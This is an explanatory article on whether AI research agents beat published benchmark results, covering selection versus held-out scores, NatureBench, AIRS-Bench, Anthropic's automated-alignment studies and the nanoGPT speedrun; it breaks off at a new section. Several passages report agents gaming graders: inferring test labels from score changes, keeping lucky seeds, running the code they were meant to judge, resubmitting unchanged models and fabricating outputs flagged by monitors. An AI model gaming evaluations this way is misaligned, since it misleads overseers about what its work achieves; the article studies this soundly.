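# Do AI research agents beat published results, and do their gains hold up when checked?

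## What it means for an agent to beat a published result

A research agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that plans, writes code, runs experiments and revises its work with little or no human help. Most of the evidence about these agents comes from problems with a measurable outcome, such as how often a classifier picks the right label or how closely a model predicts a molecule's energy. The grader, usually a program and sometimes a judge, turns a submission into a score. Papers report scores on many of the same problems, and the best published score, called the "state of the art", is the one for the agent to beat.

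In 2026 several groups reported agents that beat published results. How meaningful such a report is depends a good deal on how the agent got its score. Open-ended research, the subject of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), often has no such score, and results on graded tasks are weak evidence of how well agents can do it.

### One cycle of the loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a small, much-copied version of the loop. The agent may edit only one file, a script that trains a small language model. Each experiment has five minutes of training time and one metric, how well the trained model predicts text. The agent edits the script, runs the training and reads the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change; if not, it restores the earlier version. Then it starts again.

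An engineer writing for O'Reilly left this loop running overnight on a rented graphics processor. Of 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The model's prediction error fell by 5.9%. The biggest single gain came in the fourth experiment, when the agent halved the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. However, a code-checking tool on the machine kept changing one setting from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file and before the experiment ran. The scores looked plausible, and the agent carried on, wasting roughly four hours of computing. An agent's reported score can therefore come from a different program than the one in its log.

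Larger systems run many such cycles at once. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), eight workers share a pool of candidate programs. Higher-ranked candidates are more likely to become the starting point for the next change, and a worker occasionally merges two candidates into one.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the core procedure these systems share. At each step t, from 1 to T, the agent changes its training script, trains a model h_t and asks for feedback on a fixed set of examples. After T steps, it picks the model that scored best on those examples and reports it with that same score.

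### Data splits, seeds and two kinds of score

Machine learning researchers split their data into three sets. They train a model on the training data, compare versions of it on validation data kept out of training, and choose one. They then estimate its performance on the test data, which influenced neither the training nor the choice. Bertran and colleagues note that in the textbook workflow, the researcher uses the test set only once. In practice, researchers reuse the same public test sets for years, so a published score may partly reflect choices people made with knowledge of the test set.

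Hambardzumyan and colleagues add one more split. Their agents train on 80% of the labelled data. Scores on a separate 10% guide the search, and the agents see those scores but never the labels. Another 10%, which plays no part in the search, is used to choose which candidate to submit. The final result is that candidate's score on the benchmark's own test set.

A selection score is the score used to decide which attempt to keep. A held-out score comes from data or seeds that were not used to build or choose the attempt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines an attempt's inflation as its selection score minus its held-out score.

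An agent can lead on the selection score, which it optimises, and still trail on held-out data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, on Quran recitation data, using a metric where lower is better and zero is the best possible score. The agents could optimise on only one part of the data. On that part, the best Codex run scored 0.0075 and the best Claude run 0.0441. On the held-out part, the same two runs scored 0.0869 and 0.0796, which puts Claude ahead. Another Codex run scored 0.0451 on the first part and 0.5882 on the held-out part. Five runs are enough to show that a lead can disappear on new examples, but far too few to rank the two agents.

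Chance also affects scores. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it can determine things like a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The same code may give a different score with a different seed. The difference is sometimes trivial, but in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, one training update repeated with five seeds produced the desired click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft of that paper had reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that training could not repair the fault.

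The agent also adds randomness, because a language model given the same task twice will usually write different code. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from real AI research problems, the best of three runs scored 80.4, while the average was 30.75. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only the higher one will greatly overestimate what another run is likely to score.

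### How a hidden test set becomes a validation set

*NatureBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 90 tasks drawn from papers in Nature-family journals. The agent cannot see the correct answers, which are stored on a server, but it can submit predictions repeatedly during the four hours it has for each task. After each submission, the server returns the raw scores, the distance from the published result and the best score so far.

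Every score gives the agent some information about the test answers, even though it never sees them. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a server returns only the number correct. A program could submit "yes" for every question, then switch one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After about a hundred submissions, it would have the complete answer key. Ordinary research agents use the scores less directly, by trying a different model and keeping it if the score goes up. That decision still depends on the test answers, and the agent's next idea builds on it.

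A set of examples is therefore a validation set if it is used in the loop, whatever its label and however well the server guards it. Very little feedback is enough to guide the agents. Bertran and colleagues replaced the numerical score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", and on all eight datasets the agents did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better.

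The reported score may still be roughly right. In the ordinary runs of that experiment, with at least 5,000 validation examples per dataset, validation and held-out scores stayed close together throughout. A best score from *NatureBench* is a selection score, and measuring how much it is inflated requires a further set of examples on which the agent got no feedback.

### Four claims behind one word

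Beating a published result can mean getting a better score than the one reported in a paper. *NatureBench* measures this with a relative gap g: the agent's score minus the published score, divided by the absolute value of the published score, with the sign reversed on metrics where lower is better. A g of zero or more counts as a match and a g above 0.1 as a clear win.

Comparing an agent's score with a published one is simple, but the published score was produced on different hardware and with a different budget. When the benchmark's builders gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source papers and told it to reproduce the published methods, its score was above the published one or within 5% of it on only 30 of the 90 tasks. They attributed most of the failures to the limited computing budget and the agent's shortcomings. Either way, a published score is a poor guide to what the published method would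 achieve in the agent's circumstances.

The claim that an agent beat a published method is stronger when someone has rerun that method under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* comes close to this. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 cumulative hours of work. Both sides used the same models and metric, but they did not put in the same amount of effort.

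*Athanor* (2026) shows a halfway case, in which the published model was measured again but not retrained. Four agents turned a raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant that scored 67.3 on a suite of benchmarks, against 66.5 for the assistant released by the model's own vendor. The same evaluator scored both. The vendor's training had relied on larger models as teachers.

A third claim is that the agent's method also wins on new data. *Athanor* offers some support, with scores of 48.2 and 47.9 on a second suite that the agents did not know existed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports fixes for misbehaviour that also worked on withheld benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with. The weak-to-strong gain, however, disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers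 on an alignment task*.

A "method" can mean the finished program or the idea behind it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, separated the two on 18 classification tasks. They used one portion of the data to pick a winning idea and its best program. They then used another portion to score that program alongside new programs that agents wrote from the same idea. The chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points in one set-up and 0.80 in the other, while the new programs beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. The larger figures are relevant to someone who wants to run the code, and the smaller ones to someone who wants to learn a technique from it.

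Last, the claim may be that the agent found something new. A score doesn't measure novelty, because an agent can win with a familiar trick or lose with an original idea. For example, halving a batch size improved Karpathy's script but taught people little. *NatureBench* sorts its agents' valid successes by how they came about, and in the largest category, 45.5%, the agent had recast a scientific problem as a standard prediction task.

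### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 80.0%. An agent makes 30 attempts at the same task, and its best scores 81.2%. On the *NatureBench* scale g is 1.2 divided by 80.0, or 0.015, which is a match; a clear win would take more than 88.0%. So far the agent has scored above a printed number. To say more, a reader has to know:

- Whether the agent saw scores on these examples while it worked. If so, 81.2 is a selection score, and the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to flatter the attempt that earned it.
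- What the kept attempt scores on examples that nobody used to build or choose it.
- How many examples the test contains. With 250, the whole lead is three answers; with 10,000 it is 120.
- Whether each figure comes from one seed or an average over several, and how far apart the seeds fall.
- Whether 30 is the full count, or whether somebody abandoned earlier runs that went badly.
- What the published method scores when rerun with the same data, evaluator and computing budget, and with comparable effort spent on tuning it.
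- Whether the program does the task at all, or uses an exploit, such as looking up the test answers.
- What the agent changed, and whether anyone had done it before.

Suppose both methods are then scored on the same fresh examples. The agent's program gets 80.4, so its original score was inflated by 0.8 points. The published method, when rerun, gets 80.6. An honest write-up of this experiment could report both that the agent exceeded the number in the paper and that its method shows no advantage over the published one.

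### Three views of the evidence

Anthropic holds that agents already beat published methods wherever a program can score the outcome, and concludes from the weak-to-strong study that automated research on such problems "is already practical". The *Athanor* team makes a similar case for training language models.

*NatureBench* argues that agents often come close to published results but seldom clearly exceed them. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published score on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

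The remaining view is that a higher score proves little until someone retests it on data the search didn't use. Hu and Tang support this view with results from loops in which final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when 16 examples were used for selection, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were used.

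## The case that agents already beat published methods

People who think agents already beat published methods mostly point to how many ideas an agent can try. They argue that an agent can beat a researcher without having better ideas, as long as a program can score the task and the agent has enough computing time to try hundreds of ideas while a person tries a few.

AI researchers call the ability to guess which ideas are worth trying "research taste." Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of it by running many cheap experiments. They could stumble on an idea that a researcher with excellent taste would have picked, or succeed in a direction that the researcher would have abandoned.

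When Karpathy ran autoresearch himself, his agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or one in 35, according to Fortune (2026). If every experiment had the same independent chance of success, a person who tried ten would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one improvement, and an agent that tried 100 would have about a 94% chance. Real experiments build on each other, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how an agent that can keep running experiments cheaply can find improvements despite a low success rate.

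If this is right, the hard part of research on such problems moves from having ideas to designing good tests. Anthropic draws the same conclusion but cautions that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most problems in its field are much messier.

### The weak-to-strong study

Anthropic's problem, weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the teacher and a larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, as the student. The main task is to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student has to learn from those labels without seeing the correct ones.

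The study's measure is "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80% (invented figures), a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR. In this example, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. The change would be larger if the gap between teacher and ceiling were narrower, because the formula divides by that gap.

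The human baseline of 0.23 was the best result two of the authors got in a week with four earlier methods. The simplest method trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third uses no labels and draws on what the student already knows. The last trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had separate workspaces but shared findings on a forum and copied one another's code. The team removed all labels from the workspaces, so the agents tested ideas by sending predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The 0.97 result took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

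Several different methods did well. One scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped the data. Another scored 0.68 by training first on the examples the teacher labeled with the most confidence, then on all of them. The most elaborate method Wen and colleagues describe combined 16 trained models and scored 0.93. The weakest of their five published examples scored 0.62, still far above the two researchers' best. Wen and colleagues had expected many of these directions to fail.

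Some human guidance helped. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Nine agents run without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. But agents told to propose, plan, code and test in a fixed order did worse than agents left to decide for themselves.

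There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.97. The agents never saw the test labels, and some test examples came from different datasets than the training examples, but the server accepted unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set", which makes 0.97 a selection score. It also comes from a single team of nine agents that shared their work, so it amounts to one run of the system and is weak evidence of what a second team would reach.

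The agents also found exploits. Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Some worked out a few test labels from changes in the server's score. In the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found patterns in the data that let them ignore the teacher, and in coding they also ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the authors had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the exploits it found.

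The team used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to exploit, and used mathematics and coding only to test whether ideas carried over. They applied two of the agents' best chat methods to those two tasks, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

| Method found on the chat task | Mathematics (PGR) | Coding (PGR) |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 0.94 | 0.47 |
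| Second | 0.75 | Worse than without it |

The coding result of 0.47 is about half the chat score but still twice the human baseline. The second method failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. The results on these new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed either method on them, but they cover only two methods and two tasks.

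Testing on a different dataset also misses some exploits. Wen and colleagues found that on mathematics and coding, the ideas that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on test examples from other sources, evidently because those examples contained the same patterns. An idea can therefore pass a test on different data even if it has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

In the last check, at production scale, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset about helpful answers. The method gained 0.5 points on held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, while the technical account calls it one of the top ones and says it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit the larger model's judgments well enough,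 since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. That explanation is plausible but untested, so for now the production result is a null result for one method.

The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can outdo a short, serious human effort on one well-defined problem, and that at least one of their methods works beyond the data used to find it. The study's phrase "already practical" describes the agents' search better than the methods it produced.

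### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Wen and colleagues recommended that future work test agents' ideas on entirely separate data. A follow-up from some of the same people, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did so from the start. Agents had to devise extra training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

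For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed methods and trained a small model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the result. A second model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

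The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark's score, much like PGR, is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new training closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions (the nth root of the product of n fractions), so an agent that scores zero on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, for example, have a geometric mean of zero but an ordinary average of 0.53. A method also failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions.

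Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents could not see. The agents' top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then took whichever of the leading methods scored best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Nobody had used those conversations to select a method for these models, so the test was clean. The method beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

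The number of benchmarks mattered. When agents optimised for only one, the resulting method did not carry over to new tests. This may be the paper's most useful finding for someone setting up such a search, because it suggests that the earlier study's weakness came partly from the target the agents were given.

For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI tools to look up papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds.

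The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. The average is that low partly because, on three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour each in model fees compared with the $150 an hour paid to each researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the agents' figure excludes the cost of graphics processors.

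Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, so they could not fix a bad setting or drop an approach that failed, while the agents saw every result and tried again. The agents' headline figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for a failure, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. They prefer to read the result as a case for having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

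The agents' methods scored higher than the human ideas on benchmarks that the agents had been optimising. The results on the hidden benchmark compare the agents' methods only with an untrained model, so they show that the agents' fixes are real, but not whether the fixes would beat the human ideas there, or by how much. The human ideas were also first drafts, not published methods that researchers had spent months improving.

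The team also tested whether human ideas make a good starting point. It gave 30 new runs one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues infer that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, though they note that both groups had read the same survey of human research before they began. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the agents would do without the literature. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

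The agents relied heavily on that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an extension of a published approach. For power-seeking, 95% used one established family of techniques. When the team required more novelty, the winning methods became more unusual than the human proposals, as rated by another model. In the simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

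A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as involving cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three of its ranking, and none became a reported result. This is a much better record than in the weak-to-strong study, though according to the paper, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

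The paper's closest comparison with an established method is between an agent's solution and Anthropic's own alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of that training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best solution scored 65% on the simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, which had received the full training, scored 72%. The agent's result is impressive given that its solution used only around 2,400 training examples, but it still fell short, even though the agent had been optimising for the same kind of conversation used to score it.

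The paper's wording has become more careful since it first appeared. The version on Anthropic's research blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", and the later abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

### Agents against a moving record

In both of Anthropic's studies, the humans stopped working after a fixed time. Contests over training speed are different because programmers keep improving the code in public and anyone can time it.

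Karpathy's agent searched for improvements to nanochat, his code for training small chat models. It ran the search on a small model, and Karpathy then applied the 20 changes it found to a larger one. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% reduction on code that skilled people had been tuning for months. The agent caught one oversight by the code's maintainers, who had not applied regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting, to a group of the model's weights.

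The larger model gives this result some independent support, since the agent had not tuned its changes there. However, the main result comes from one search, and the baseline was the existing code, not a result from a paper. The same loop has also worked on ordinary software. O'Reilly mentions that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used it on the company's template engine and made pages render 53% faster after 93 automated changes.

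The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest created by Keller Jordan, provides a proper record to beat. Entrants try to train a small GPT model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. One track fixes the model and the data, so entrants may change only how training proceeds, mainly the optimizer, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its weights. The winner is the entrant who reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. Validation loss is the model's prediction error on text held out from training.

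Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

A lead of 60 steps is about 2%. It counts under the contest's rules, which require a result to clear a statistical threshold so that nobody can win with a lucky seed. The record it beat had also been improving quickly. When the experiment began, the best public entry stood at 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the agents' logs. People then overtook the agents partway through, and the agents retook the lead in a final session.

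The agents did so largely with human ideas. They could read other entrants' proposals, and the final Claude entry relied on an optimizer variant that a contestant had just published. Claude had stopped working, and it found the variant only because the team's restart prompted it to look at the latest proposals. Prime Intellect also ran a version in which the agents had to come up with new ideas, and those agents could not improve on the baseline. The work wasn't fully autonomous either. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it had fixated on.

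The agents tended to keep adding changes without checking whether the earlier ones still helped. In one especially thorough round of pruning, Claude removed components one at a time and retuned some settings. This improved the record by about 20 steps, a third of its final margin over the best human entry. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, the agents often tested which parts of a method mattered, and the methods stopped growing more complex after the early stages.

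In August Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale and under stricter conditions. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, none of which had internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train its method on eight fixed seeds and average a loss below 3.27859, slightly under the nominal target. By the company's estimate, a method with no real advantage would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. If the noise follows a bell curve, this implies that a single run's loss typically varies by about 0.0013 from one seed to the next. The agents were working with differences of that size. The better ones accounted for this by testing borderline ideas on three seeds before running all eight, and by retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the recipe.

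The best agent, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, beating the record Claude had set in May with the help of other people's proposals. The result is strong evidence that agents have improved, and that a good one can rediscover much of what a community of specialists has worked out. Fable 5 was well ahead of the other models, though. Opus 5 came second with 2,920, and GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 in about a day, compared with 2,950 in May, when it had more time and access to public proposals.

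The eight seeds guard against luck in training, but the agents had been reading the loss on the same validation text throughout, so a recipe could still suit that text a little too well. Chance also affects an agent's search. After 24 hours, the results of two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so 2,726 is the result of a selected run.

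By then the human record had also improved. The latest claim, still awaiting acceptance by the contest, was 2,600 steps, so Fable 5 had covered about 82% of the distance from the baseline to the best human result. Unlike the isolated agents, the human contestants could build on one another's work. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The winning recipes all combined ideas similar to ones already in the literature.

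## The case that clear wins over published results are rare

The handful of successes described so far come from problems that the people running the agents chose, so they can't show how often agents beat published results. Measuring that requires fixing a set of tasks in advance, running agents on all of them and counting the failures. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this, and on all three most attempts fell short of the published results.

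### Ninety tasks from Nature-family papers

The largest of them, *NatureBench*, came out in June 2026. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University started with about 5,500 articles published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. They looked for papers that claimed a record on some measure of quality, used public data and could be turned into a test that a program can grade. About 200 papers qualified, and the researchers made tasks from 90 of them. The tasks include identifying cancer genes from biological networks, predicting the products of chemical reactions and predicting the function of stretches of DNA.

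The agent gets a task description and the data, but not the paper or its method, and it can't search the web. It has four hours and, on most tasks, one graphics processor. The builders ran each of twelve models once per task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, cost an average of about $22 per task in model fees. Some models' training data may have included the source papers, which would make the tasks easier for them.

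Written as a formula, the relative gap from the first section is:

g = d × (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

Here d is 1 if a higher score is better and −1 if a lower score is better. For a task with several datasets, g is the average over the datasets, counting any dataset without a valid submission as −1.

The chemical reaction task is scored by accuracy, so d is 1. The published method predicts the right product 90.8% of the time, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 58.5% of the time. The agent's g is therefore (0.585 − 0.908) / 0.908, or about −0.36. For an error metric, d is −1. If the published error is 0.50 and an agent reduces it to 0.44, g is −1 × (0.44 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.12, which is above the 0.1 needed for a clear win.

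Accuracy can't exceed 1, so no agent can clearly beat a published accuracy above about 0.909. If the published accuracy is 0.95, for example, even a perfect agent gets a g of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. A clear win is barely possible on the reaction task, where it takes an accuracy of nearly 99.9%.

The same improvement can also give a different g depending on how a paper reports it. Raising accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96 gives a g of 0.011, but reporting the same change as a fall in error rate from 0.05 to 0.04 gives a g of 0.2. A count of clear wins therefore leaves out some large improvements on tasks where the published method was already very accurate.

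Very small published errors cause the opposite problem. If the published error is 0.001 and the agent's is 0.01, g is −9. A few results like this lower Opus 4.7's average to −4.54, although its median is −0.007. The builders sensibly rely on counts of matches and clear wins instead.

### What the agents achieved

Opus 4.7 matched or beat the published score on 43 of the 90 tasks (47.8%) and clearly beat it on 16 (17.8%). GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 14 clear wins each, and GPT-5.5 had 13. With one run per task, these differences are too small to rank the leading models. The weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, had one clear win.

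The median of −0.007 means that Opus 4.7 typically finished within about a percent of the published score, but clear wins were rare and unevenly spread. Opus 4.7 had clear wins on 4 of the 13 physical modelling tasks but only 1 of the 14 biomedical ones. None of the twelve models had a clear win on any of the five relational reasoning tasks, although most of them matched the published score on three. Either metrics close to their ceiling or strong published methods could explain that pattern.

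Some of the clear wins may be less impressive than they look. *NatureBench* grades each dataset on one main metric, while the original researchers may have designed their method to do well on several. An agent that optimises only that metric can get a high g without meeting the paper's other goals.

After each run, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked for shortcuts such as fabricated outputs, recovered answers and gaming of the feedback, and any run it flagged got no score. It flagged 13 of GPT-5.5's runs and none from five of the other models, including both versions of Claude Opus. Sonnet and Opus come from the same company, but models from MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek also had no runs flagged. Across all twelve models, 34 of 1,080 runs produced a score and then lost it. GPT-5.5 still matched the published score on 40 of the 76 tasks where its score stood.

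The builders also analysed how ten of the models succeeded or failed across 900 runs. About a third of the runs matched the published score. The most common route, used in 45.5% of the successes, was to recast the task as ordinary supervised prediction, or learning from labelled examples. Tuning, engineering and larger or pretrained models accounted for another 37%. Only 8.3% of the successes came from an alternative method that drew on the science of the problem.

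Opus 4.7's work on cancer genes is a good example of a clear win. Its first submission scored slightly below the published method, with a g of −0.017. It had chosen a neural network designed for graphs, which suited the data, and then trained many versions and averaged their predictions. By the sixth submission, g had reached 0.177. *NatureBench* counts this as a genuine success but notes that the agent had not proposed a new way to identify cancer genes.

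Agents did better when they used the same broad family of methods as the source paper, matching the published score in 37.7% of those runs compared with 29.6% of the others. The scientists' approach may have been better, or the tasks whose published methods were familiar to the agents may have been easier.

### Following the paper was harder than ignoring it

To find faulty tasks before the main experiment, the builders gave two models the source papers and told them to reproduce the published methods. As a result, they dropped 45 tasks and repaired 17. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score or exceeded it on 30 of the final 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21.

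Both models succeeded on 16 tasks, where the median g was very close to zero (−0.0026). This is good evidence that the published scores for those tasks are accurate and that the grader measures the same thing as the paper. But on 55 of the 90 tasks, neither model got within 5%. The builders say faulty tasks are not the main reason.

Opus 4.6 did better without the paper, reaching the same standard on 41 tasks. Reproducing the published methods faithfully often required heavier training and more complicated software than four hours allowed. Without the paper, an agent could choose a less demanding method.

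### How the open grader affects the win rate

The agents could query the test grader throughout, and scoring time didn't count against their time limit. Their best scores are therefore selection scores, as the first section explained, and the win rates count the tasks on which an agent's best submission passed the threshold for a win. On the DNA task, GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions, and the best, its 220th, still scored 14% below the published result.

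This probably inflates the match rate more than the rate of clear wins. Suppose a published accuracy is 0.80, the test has 1,000 examples, and an agent writes programs whose true accuracy is 0.795. One such program will score 0.80 or higher about 35% of the time, depending on which examples happen to be in the test. If the agent submits five and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one matches rises to about 88%. Real submissions tend to fail on the same examples, so the true figure would be lower. But even with hundreds of submissions, there is practically no chance that one of these programs would pass 0.88, the threshold for a clear win, by luck alone.

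Opus 4.7's median is so close to zero that a little luck must have been enough to decide whether it matched the published method on many tasks. Its 47.8% is best read as an upper estimate of how often it would match the published methods on fresh data with the same budget. The 17.8% is more robust, except on tasks with very small test sets. Any distortion from the open grader would make agents look better than they are, so it wouldn't weaken the argument that clear wins are rare.

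### Twenty machine learning tasks and four wins

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks and many more runs. The team, from Meta, Oxford and University College London, drew 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers, covering subjects such as language, mathematics, molecules and forecasting. Agents received no starter code and no information about the published method or its score. They had the scoring script but not the test labels, and each run lasted 24 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

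The team tested 14 agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the program that organises its search. Each agent attempted every task at least ten times, so each task received at least 140 attempts.

The benchmark's scoring avoids the ceiling problem by measuring how far a score is from perfect. It first converts each score s as follows:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

The normalised score is then:

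(φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst))

"Worst" is the lowest score that any run got on the task. A normalised score of 0 matches that run, and 1 matches the published result. Suppose the worst accuracy is 0.50 and the published accuracy is 0.95. An agent with 0.90 accuracy then scores 0.70, and one with 0.99 scores 1.70. The second agent makes four-fifths fewer errors than the published result, and its normalised score reflects that improvement, but its g would be only 0.042. But the scale depends on the worst run, so one terrible attempt can raise the score of any agent that falls short of the published result.

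The average normalised score was 0.24, counting failed runs as zero. Fewer than 60% of runs produced a valid submission. Only 1.58% of results exceeded the published score, and these came from four tasks. The team counted a task as a win if even one run beat the paper. This rule is generous, because if each run had a 1% chance of success, 140 runs would produce at least one win about 75% of the time.

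The table gives the best run on each of the four, with g added to allow comparison with *NatureBench*.

| Task | Published score | Best agent run | g | Main difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.029 | Agent combined two language models; the paper used one |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.047 | Agent averaged three models; the paper trained one with a new objective |
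| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.035 | Agent trained a newer language model |
| Ride-share forecasting (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | 0.027 | Agent trained on this dataset; the paper's general-purpose model had not |

None of the four results would count as a clear win under the 10% rule, and all of them use standard techniques. A machine learning engineer would probably try an ensemble or a newer model early on, so these results come more from room for improvement in the published methods than from any discovery by the agents.

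The 16 losses are stronger evidence than the four wins. On each of the 16 tasks, none of at least 140 attempts beat the published result, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the losses of the models Lupidi and colleagues tested.

### One success in fifteen runs

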